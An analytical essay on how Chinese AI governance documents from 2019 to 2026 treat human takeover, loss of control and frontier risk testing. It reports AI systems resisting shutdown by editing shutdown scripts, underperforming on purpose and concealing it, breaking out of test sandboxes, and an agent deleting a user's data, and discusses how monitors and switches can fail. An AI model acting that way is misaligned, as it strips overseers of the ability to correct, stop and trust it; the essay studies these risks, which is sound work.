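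It is also unclear who holds these rights. The Chinese text gives them to 人类, "humankind", but only an individual can decline a service or leave a conversation. The right to halt a system is harder to assign. A passenger might reasonably stop a driverless taxi, but one customer should not be able to switch off a chatbot for everyone else.

Later articles clarify the term a little. Suppliers must give users a simple way to leave "AI mode" (Article 16). They must also monitor their systems, guard against systemic faults and be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law (Article 17). Those parties could be users, operators or the authorities. Under Article 22, users should learn how to operate and maintain AI products and what to do in an emergency.

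Article 17 also relates to an older meaning of "controllable". The 2018 standard on secure and controllable products restricts the kind of remote access a supplier would need to take over a misbehaving AI system. The Norms avoid this conflict by having the supplier *assist* an intervention, under the law, but they do not specify who may order one.

The committee gave itself the job of interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation. CSET's translators note that the document does not specify how the Norms will be enforced and mentions no punishments.

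### What kind of system, and what takeover assumes

Other documents of the period show that people had limited systems in mind when they wrote about AI. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, written with companies including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, credited AI's successes to "specialized AI", which does one task within clear boundaries, and described AI as a whole as still at an early stage. Most of China's 2,500 or so AI companies worked on computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*, issued in Shanghai that August, called the period an "age of weak artificial intelligence" and classed AI products legally as tools.

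The Shanghai guidelines also show what "loss of control" meant to people who worked on AI law. According to the guidelines, developers may lose control over the technology if an algorithm is a black box, meaning they cannot explain how it reaches its decisions. An attack on a system's data could also leave the system unusable or "out of control". The guidelines mention future systems with "self-awareness" only in a passage on legal liability, where the concern is who would pay for the damage.

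Takeover is a reasonable demand for tools of this kind, though it suits some better than others. It means that the work continues with a human in charge, unlike the right to halt a system in the 2021 Norms. It suits a car best, because a person can drive one. In a chemical plant, an operator may be able to switch from automatic to manual control, which can be much safer than shutting everything down mid-reaction. Takeover suits a recommendation algorithm badly, because nobody can choose videos by hand for hundreds of millions of people. The practical remedies there are to let users opt out or to fall back on something simpler, such as showing posts in chronological order. The 2021 rights of refusal and withdrawal suit that case well.

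Even with a car, takeover works only if somebody notices the problem soon enough. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road and steer will have travelled nearly 280 metres. Article 6 of the AIIA pledge addresses the need to notice problems by asking for systems whose decisions people can monitor, explain and predict. But this kind of monitoring is meant to catch faults, which are not deliberately hidden, and a system capable of deception, in the International AI Safety Report's sense, could appear normal on every indicator.

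The person who notices a problem also needs access to the controls, authority to use them and enough skill to do the job, which is presumably why the 2021 Norms ask users to learn emergency procedures. Skill fades when a machine does the work every day. Access is easy to arrange for one plant or one vehicle, but much harder for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because no single operator can take it over.

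Finally, the drafters assumed that the system would let people take over, and the texts contain no provisions for one that resists. The AIIA's Article 5 calls for resistance to tampering and for human takeover within a few lines, and the 2021 Norms call for AI that is resilient, adaptive and hard to interfere with, as well as always under human control. These demands don't conflict in ordinary software, which has no goals of its own and can use a password to keep attackers out while letting the operator in. They might conflict in an agent that pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles. If the agent treats its operator as a source of interference, the qualities that protect it from hackers would also help it resist the operator.

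### Whether frontier language continues the idea

There is a good case that the early principles are connected to the later frontier safety commitments. The AIIA, which drafted the takeover clause, also issued the company safety commitments of December 2024. A framework announced in Shanghai in July 2025 built on those commitments and added the prevention of frontier AI risks, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. The 2021 wording also survives in the measures of April 2026, which require ethics reviewers to examine "controllability and trustworthiness", among other things, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Beijing Principles already expressed concern about very advanced AI, so that concern did not first come from abroad in 2023. In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy also recommended a cautious approach to research on artificial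 general intelligence, in a white paper otherwise about stability, explainability and fairness.

The case for a break starts with the 2019 documents, whose drafters put the clauses on control and the clauses on advanced AI in different parts and did not connect them. They asked developers to make current systems controllable and researchers to think about future ones. Later writers connected the two by asking whether people could keep control of a system capable of working against them, which calls for different remedies. An off switch and a trained operator are enough for a faulty tool, but if the system might hide what it is doing, developers have to find out before release what it can do and whether it is inclined to do it.

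The break matters more, because a developer could have met every demand in the 2019 texts and still had no defence against a system that concealed its behaviour or copied itself elsewhere. The aim that people should have final authority carried over, along with the institutions and much of the vocabulary. The AIIA's Article 5 therefore does not prove that Chinese industry was already worried about rogue AI in 2019. The "Long-term Planning" clause in the Beijing Principles is better evidence of early concern, although it calls only for research.

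## How Chinese scientists and institutes took up frontier risk

In May 2023, Zeng Yi, lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing Principles, joined other Chinese academics and industry leaders in signing a much blunter warning. The one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no specific demands, but Singer and colleagues think that signatures from such prominent people, together with China's participation in the Bletchley summit that November, made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China.

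Chinese researchers were also publishing work on the problem by then, including surveys of alignment methods and a benchmark, SALAD-Bench, that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. But they had not agreed on a list of demands for developers or governments.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The first meeting, in Oxford, ended with a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a notice from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, Zhang urged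 governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate a system's safety before training it as well as before deploying it.

The second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories opposed AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Yao signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

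The lines on copying, power and deception all concern loss of control in the strong sense, because an AI system that behaved in these ways could prevent the human takeover that the AIIA proposed in 2019.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from FAR.AI, a research group involved in the dialogues. Enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of commitment, but few scientists anywhere had presented such a list to officials within a day of writing it.

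The group turned to enforcement in Venice later in 2024. The text, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to prove to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Governments would coordinate through an international body and could bar developers that ignored global standards from their markets. Experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Futurism complained that the signatories offered many remedies but were vague about how the dangers might arise, which is fair of the Venice text but less fair of the Beijing one. Yao signed the first three statements, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, signed two of them.

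At their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked developers for safety assurances and called for global red lines on AI *behaviour* that outsiders could verify. They also called for investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference lists Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo of the start-up Stepfun and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the signatories. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, also signed.

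The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, is mostly about misuse. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell signed it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories said governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and should put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered such delays particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall these models after release. This demand is awkward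 for the many Chinese companies that publish their weights.

The London text mentions loss of control near the end, as a future risk. The same scientists had sounded more alarmed about it nine months earlier in Shanghai. They may have judged that governments would act sooner on hackers and pathogens, which both Washington and Beijing already fear.

### CnAISDA

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, several of the same people began to want a Chinese one. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists became more supportive of the idea after remarks by the physicist Max Tegmark. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month and later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the capital. Other groups also seem to have been competing to become China's institute, and for months outsiders could not tell which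 would be chosen.

In the end the government did not have to choose. During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the main contenders launched a network together, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, publisher of the 2019 principles;
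- the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- CAICT;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which is under the industry ministry, like CAICT.

Unlike the others, CCID has done little work on AI, but it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's trade body. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry among the safety researchers. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the association's leading figures. Fu Ying has publicly championed the association, although its website does not mention her.

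The wording differs between English and Chinese. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. The English version of a document it shared at its launch calls for people to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold fixes in advance the point at which somebody must act, and a general duty to warn does not.

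CnAISDA is not a safety institute by the British standard. The UK institute, unlike CnAISDA, had its own money and staff to test models, with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA leaves testing to its members, and Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. Its diplomatic role arose from a practical need. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the international network of AI safety institutes had left China out at the start, so Chinese experts needed a body that could ask to join.

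There are also reasons to take CnAISDA seriously. Its founders included catastrophic risk in its launch text, whereas France and India launched their counterparts in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. For some months, the only evidence of official support was its own leaders' word. Then in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's state planning agency, said publicly that institutions had set it up with government support. He was speaking at a session on development and safety that CnAISDA organised at the World AI Conference, the first of the conference's main sessions to deal explicitly with safety. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. According to Tsinghua University, the association has since said that it will continue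 research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards. Evidence on whether China tests its models for dangerous abilities still comes mainly from the association's members, above all in Shanghai.

### A United Nations route

CnAISDA's launch text gives the United Nations the central role in consultation and the safety institutes a supporting one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by a second group of experts, sets out the UN's role in more detail. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-founded body that holds a yearly summit in the town of Wuzhen, released the report there on 8 November 2025. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, and from universities in Britain, Germany and Russia.

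They argue that AI risks cross borders while rules apply only within them, and that governance is fragmenting. They count about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, using a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of the rise comes from extra coverage. They also blame export controls and "technological blockades" for making cooperation harder. They propose a UN-centred system that would include developing countries, divide responsibilities clearly and prepare for major global risks.

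A UN system would give every country a voice, which fits Beijing's wish for an equal part in setting standards. But it is less suited to urgent work on frontier models, because most UN members have none to test. The London signatories, by contrast, placed a particular responsibility on the United States and China.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led the follow-up, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published a year later. It ranks crime and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers because they already do harm. It defines catastrophic risk much as IDAIS would, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication, but says that too little is known about what could trigger it. Where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, the report calls on developers to test for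 dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the options of "human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown". This repeats the takeover clause of 2019 but adds testing beforehand. Of the 24 countries whose readiness the report assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for constraining what a deployed system is permitted to do.

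### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The most developed Chinese scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It grew out of the "45-degree law" that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in July 2024. Zhou wants capability and safety to advance at the same rate, which would trace a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds a "yellow line" below the red lines. Models below the yellow line need only basic tests, while those above it need stricter safeguards. The paper presents the yellow line as an extension of policies that Anthropic and others had already adopted.

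The laboratory and Concordia turned this into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To place a model relative to these lines, evaluators consider what it can do, who might cause the harm and where the model runs. For example, the same skill at writing attack code is less worrying in a model confined to a sealed laboratory than in an AI agent with internet access.

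The placement determines what the developer should do. A green model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and none crossed a red line. The models included DeepSeek's V3 and R1, six from Alibaba's Qwen family, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several of Meta's Llama models.

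| Risk area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
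| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The green ratings deserve some caution. Many of the 18 models were small or old. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools, the smallest Llama scored 4.9 per cent and o4-mini scored 61.2 per cent. A model that fails 19 in 20 such tasks is unlikely to be able to copy itself to another server, so a result for "most models" is little evidence about the best ones. The models that reached yellow on self-replication and deception were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The test for uncontrolled research and development was also narrower than its name suggests. It checked whether models seem to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others, not whether they can do AI research unsupervised.

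In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) updated the tests with 13 newer models. It covered models from six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu), up from two in the first round, alongside GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 4. The team found that training data with as little as 1 to 5 per cent bad examples could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. They also found that agents that build up their own memories and tools can pick up unsafe shortcuts, and that reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. The team also added a self-replication scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination.

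Another result shows how quickly such findings become outdated. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning. Two months later, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

Groups outside Shanghai now do this work too. Zeng's institute published its own tests in February 2026, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risk. Concordia AI also monitors models.

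The Shanghai framework is now in its second edition, with red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In November 2026 Concordia and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) added a companion for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to set lower triggers for concern when they plan to publish a model's weights, because they will be unable to monitor its use or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out loss of control, arguing that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

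That is a weak reason for leaving it out. Tse and colleagues themselves explain that even innocent fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards, that downstream users may ignore fixes, and that nobody can close an open model again. Each of these makes it harder to regain control of a model that misbehaves. Evidence may be lacking only because no open model has yet been capable enough to provide it.

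The framework is voluntary for developers. The laboratory can publish a red result but cannot order another company to stop work. Z.AI's part in the companion document is therefore encouraging, because a company that helps write the thresholds will find it harder to call them impractical.

### Do officials listen?

Chinese scientists seem to have influenced the vocabulary officials use. After the Party called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* that this should include research on "frontier safety technology". At the July 2025 session Huo, the planning official, praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. The state also brings researchers into its drafting. Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, and Zeng sits on it. Research organisations and companies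 helped with the second edition of TC260's framework, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025).

The most suggestive case is Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In April 2025 Zheng briefed the Politburo at its study session on AI. The official summary referred to unprecedented risks and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. Three months later Zheng, who had not spoken publicly on frontier safety before, told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". No transcript of the briefing is public, so it is unclear whether Zheng gave the leaders the same warning or came to it afterwards.

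MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats the experts' warnings as grounds for hope. MIRI, an American research institute, has long warned of extinction from AI and has its own reasons to want China's cooperation. Singer and colleagues are more cautious. They see growing signs that CnAISDA's experts may be shaping the leadership's thinking, but say these experts hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy. They also suspect that the government backed the association largely to gain a place in international talks. When they wrote in June 2025, the experts had not yet secured substantive domestic rules, especially on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

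The number of documents also makes the movement look broader than it is. Zeng alone signed the extinction statement, helped build CnAISDA, runs the Beijing institute, co-led both World Internet Conference reports and co-authored ForesightSafety Bench. Yao and Xue appear almost as often. When a wider group spoke, it was much less specific. In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific and technological associations issued a joint initiative on AI governance. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) summarises it as a call for AI that serves the public good, improves well-being and guards against risks.

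It is also hard to tell how much scientists influence officials, because officials choose whom to invite and may favour scientists whose warnings support what they already want, such as a larger role for China in setting global rules. A stronger test of influence is whether officials accept a demand that would burden the state or its companies. The Venice signatories made such a demand when they asked that developers prove to their domestic authorities, before release, that a model will not cross a red line.

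## How loss of control entered China's national risk frameworks

If China's scientists have changed how officials think about AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework should show it. TC260 has issued a new edition every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework is voluntary, but all three editions describe AI escaping human control, so comparing them shows what changed from year to year.

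| | Framework 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Framework 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | AI already shows signs of improving itself and might outrun human control |
| Place in the taxonomy | Ethical risks of using AI | Derivative risks | Escape is a derivative risk, but deception and refusal to obey are inherent risks |
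| Main remedies | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final human decisions, circuit breakers, one-click control | Law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with a separate framework for agents |
| Asked of developers | General guidelines | Measures for each stage, such as version rollback | Safety requirements from design to withdrawal |

### A future danger, then a present one

Framework 1.0 was China's first AI safety framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It said that a future AI that obtained outside resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with people for control, could not be ruled out. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did in 2025, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. A developer who took the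 whole passage literally therefore could not have shown that a model was safe.

Accounts differ on where the first edition placed the loss-of-control scenario. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a comparison of the first two editions, lists it with derivative risks such as job losses and data centres' electricity use. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the first edition covered inherent and application risks, and that the second added derivative risks. Wen is right about the headings. The first edition put the scenario at the end of a list of ethical risks from using AI, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It offered few remedies for these risks. The most relevant was a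 call for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety. Such controls are worth having in a power station, but they would do little about a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

Framework 2.0 made the scenario more abrupt. As Reuters summarises it, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then start to gather resources, replicate and seek power. Regulators would then have only the safeguards already in place, whereas gradual progress would let them watch each generation of models and tighten the rules in time.

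The drafters accordingly made preventing loss of control a governing principle and put human control at the head of a new appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, they called there for human control at critical stages of a system so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, they suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker cuts off a system when it crosses some limit, while one-click control lets a person intervene with a single command.

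These measures go well beyond anything in 1.0, but they suit some failures better than others. A person with the final say has little time to notice a bad decision when a system makes thousands an hour. A switch stops only the copies connected to it, and in the drafters' own scenario the AI replicates. The drafters also warned about open-source models, and they proposed stronger assessment to address flaws that spread from them. Sheehan and Singer find that remedy unsatisfying.

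Framework 2.0 also discussed weapons knowledge under *shikong*, and its remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. Yet it also raised the concern that terrorists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data does not stop a model from retrieving those documents later.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes the present as well as the future. It says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. That wording, on the first page of a framework written under the regulator's guidance, is very close to the scientist Zheng Nanning's warning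 to the World AI Conference in July 2025, though they may both have drawn on another source.

TC260 gives its evidence a few pages later, in a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为). It cites industry reports of models that refused an order to shut down and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models recognised that they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse and concealed what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it.

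The break-ins fit what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, but the box names no model, company or country. It therefore avoids Zhong Yan's argument, made on *Qiushi*'s website, that the same incident proved American governance leaves too much to the market. That was prudent, since Reuters reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. But without names, readers cannot check how often models did these things or how artificial the tests were.

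The shutdown cases matter for the previous year's remedies because a model that can edit its own shutdown script can defeat a software switch within its reach. A switch that cuts the power from outside would be much harder to defeat. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and to the validity of safety tests. It describes the first challenge using *kekong*, the old word for "controllable". The people who asked for controllable AI in 2019 assumed that an operator would be able to take over, but by 2026 the committee was using the same word to discuss systems that had resisted shutdown.

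### Resistance as a defect, escape as a consequence

TC260 divides loss-of-control problems among all three branches of its taxonomy. The inherent risks include a model deceiving its evaluators or taking permissions without authorisation. This entry, headed "behaviour deviates from expectations", follows entries on hallucination (false output), unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks that slip hostile instructions into a model's input. The application risks include an agent launching a cyberattack of its own accord while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 gives this risk a separate box, which reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations and broken out of test environments. AI escaping human control is a derivative risk, which TC260 introduces at the end of a sentence about AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics.

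A single incident can therefore fall under all three headings. An agent that breaks out of a test to improve its score has deviated from expectations and has carried out an autonomous attack. If nobody can stop it, it has also escaped human control.

The division is useful in practice because it treats deception and refusal to shut down as defects, like hallucination, which every developer of language models already has to deal with. Engineers can try to reproduce a defect and measure how often it occurs, and a regulator can ask the maker to fix it. In 1.0, resource-seeking and self-copying appeared in a forecast about future self-aware machines, which a company could reasonably regard as outside its responsibility. TC260 now also gives a technical cause for unreliable safety mechanisms, which is that training may not align a model well enough for it to internalise the safety rules.

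But it is less clear who has to prevent escape if it is treated as an effect on society. TC260 groups its technical countermeasures under the same three headings. In the Chinese text, those for inherent risks take up about two pages, those for application risks about three, and those for derivative risks about one. That one page has to cover social, environmental and ethical risks as well as escape.

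The taxonomy also does not specify when a defect becomes a warning of something worse. A developer could log each failed shutdown as a bug and fix it without asking whether the failures were becoming more serious. The yellow and red lines in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework are meant to make developers ask that question.

The split affects how to read other Chinese texts. Arcesati took Xi's mention of "inherent" risks in July 2026 as a possible sign of concern about alignment, and TC260's use of the word two months later makes that reading more plausible. "Derivative" is a less reliable guide to meaning. Li Xinling (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* ("As autonomy grows, how can AI agents keep within safe boundaries?"), reports a speech by Hu Xia, a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hu uses the term for risks that arise when people use agents to launch attacks or misuse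 them in high-risk fields, which TC260 would mostly call application risks. TC260's own English translation of 3.0 is also inconsistent. It calls the category "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the measures against them.

### Agents and risk grades

Much of what is new in 3.0 concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It lists them separately among the application risks and gives them a nine-page appendix, by far the longest of its three appendices. Wen calls the change a "structural shift", because what an agent does online can now have consequences in the physical world.

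TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- Identity and permissions: an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its credentials.
- Planning: it misunderstands an instruction, strays from the task or pursues a goal that an attacker has planted.
- Execution: attackers hijack or poison the tools that it calls.
- Memory: it stores false, corrupted or sensitive information, which may then mislead it or leak.

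The committee had published a 90-page report on agents earlier in 2026. It used a similar scheme of perception, planning, memory and action, and listed eleven specific threats. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report mostly covered near-term operational problems, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter took as a hint of concern about losing control.

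The agent in these four groups is confused, hijacked or too powerful for its job, but it is not plotting against its overseers, as a model that hides its abilities might be. Some Chinese security specialists think confusion is the more realistic worry. At a computing conference in October 2026, Wei Tao, the chief technical security officer of the financial technology company Ant Group, said that people in security never worry about how bad an agent is. In Wei's view, agents are clever but childish, and very easy to mislead. The limits of control are also hard to define exactly, because agents take orders in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

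Li reports that, at the same conference, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to escape.

Reducing permissions, improving isolation and requiring a person to confirm dangerous actions would help a good deal here. These ordinary security measures would also limit what a deceptive model could do, but its overseers could not rely on test results to judge whether the limits were strong enough. One speaker at the conference proposed rules that might cover both cases. AI could plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and use resources and tools but not expand its own resources or permissions. These rules turn much of the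 1.0 scenario, in which AI gathers resources and seeks power, into limits that an engineer might try to enforce. The ban on rewriting goals would be the hardest to enforce because a system's goals are much harder to see than its permissions.

Framework 3.0 keeps the principle on preventing loss of control, and TC260's example is the behaviour of agents going out of control (智能体行为失控). The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. A different principle lists threats to human survival alongside threats to the public's rights and to national security. Hong Yanqing had explained the 2025 version of the loss-of-control principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. The 2026 wording describes a nearer-term and smaller problem, which includes cases such as an agent deleting a student's files.

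A system's risk grade determines how strict its safeguards should be. The drafters introduced three grading factors in 2.0 and kept them in 3.0: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), from the state broadcaster China National Radio, says the new edition puts more weight on matching safeguards to the grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2.0 scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt it.

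That could work well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, which has a health regulator, a known use and a countable number of patients. A general-purpose frontier model is harder to grade because it belongs to no single sector, and its use and scale mean little before release. Yet during tests, models have hidden their abilities and broken into outside systems, regardless of how many customers they had. Unless a high level of intelligence can raise the grade on its own, a very capable model still inside its developer's laboratory could get a low one.

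The advice to developers has become more detailed. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than thirty measures covering research, deployment, operation and use. These include advice that developers be able to roll a model back to an earlier version and that those who deploy it check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. Version 3.0 advises companies to build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal.

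Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted 3.0, told the state broadcaster that the evaluation system combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Outside checks matter especially for models that hide their abilities, because a developer may miss the deception or have commercial reasons not to look for it. But a third party that runs the same tests could miss it too. The framework devotes about four pages of Chinese text to guidelines for people and organisations that use AI, its longest set, and about two to guidelines for model developers.

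### How much room loss of control gets

TC260 describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) of governance, and preventing and defusing risk as governance's starting point and goal. Its only commitment on catastrophic risks is to actively research guidelines that could win consensus.

Loss of control is also one risk among many. The second edition covered nearly thirty risks, and the third has seventeen in the inherent branch alone. Of those seventeen, seven concern data, from unclear sources to poor labelling; three concern chips, software components and supply chains; and only one concerns models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. Counting entries is a crude measure of emphasis, however. The entry on unexpected model behaviour has the only box in the branch, so the drafters clearly wanted readers to notice it.

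Concern about content also appears in entries that look purely technical. One reason TC260 gives for worrying about injected instructions is that they might lead a model to produce unlawful information, a category that includes politically forbidden content but is broader. TC260 also writes that unsuitable training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values (价值观对齐) and may lead to the same result. Elsewhere in the branch, it uses "safety alignment" (安全对齐) to mean training a model to internalise safety rules. A developer could make a chatbot's answers acceptable to the censors without having made any progress on getting it to accept shutdown.

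The supply-chain entry goes back to the oldest sense of "secure and controllable". TC260 accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which creates a risk that China and others will lose access to chips, software, tools and services. The 2018 standard on secure and controllable products addressed the same fear that a supplier might exploit its customer's dependence. TC260 classifies this as an inherent risk, the same category as a model that refuses to shut down, although a foreign export ban is not a flaw in the AI itself.

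The experts in state television's report on the new edition concentrated on data and software. Wang Zhiwei, from a CAC technical centre that helped draft the edition, said China needed better routine testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Wang also wanted better coordination on data security and personal information. None of the three experts in China National Radio's version of the report mentioned AI escaping human control.

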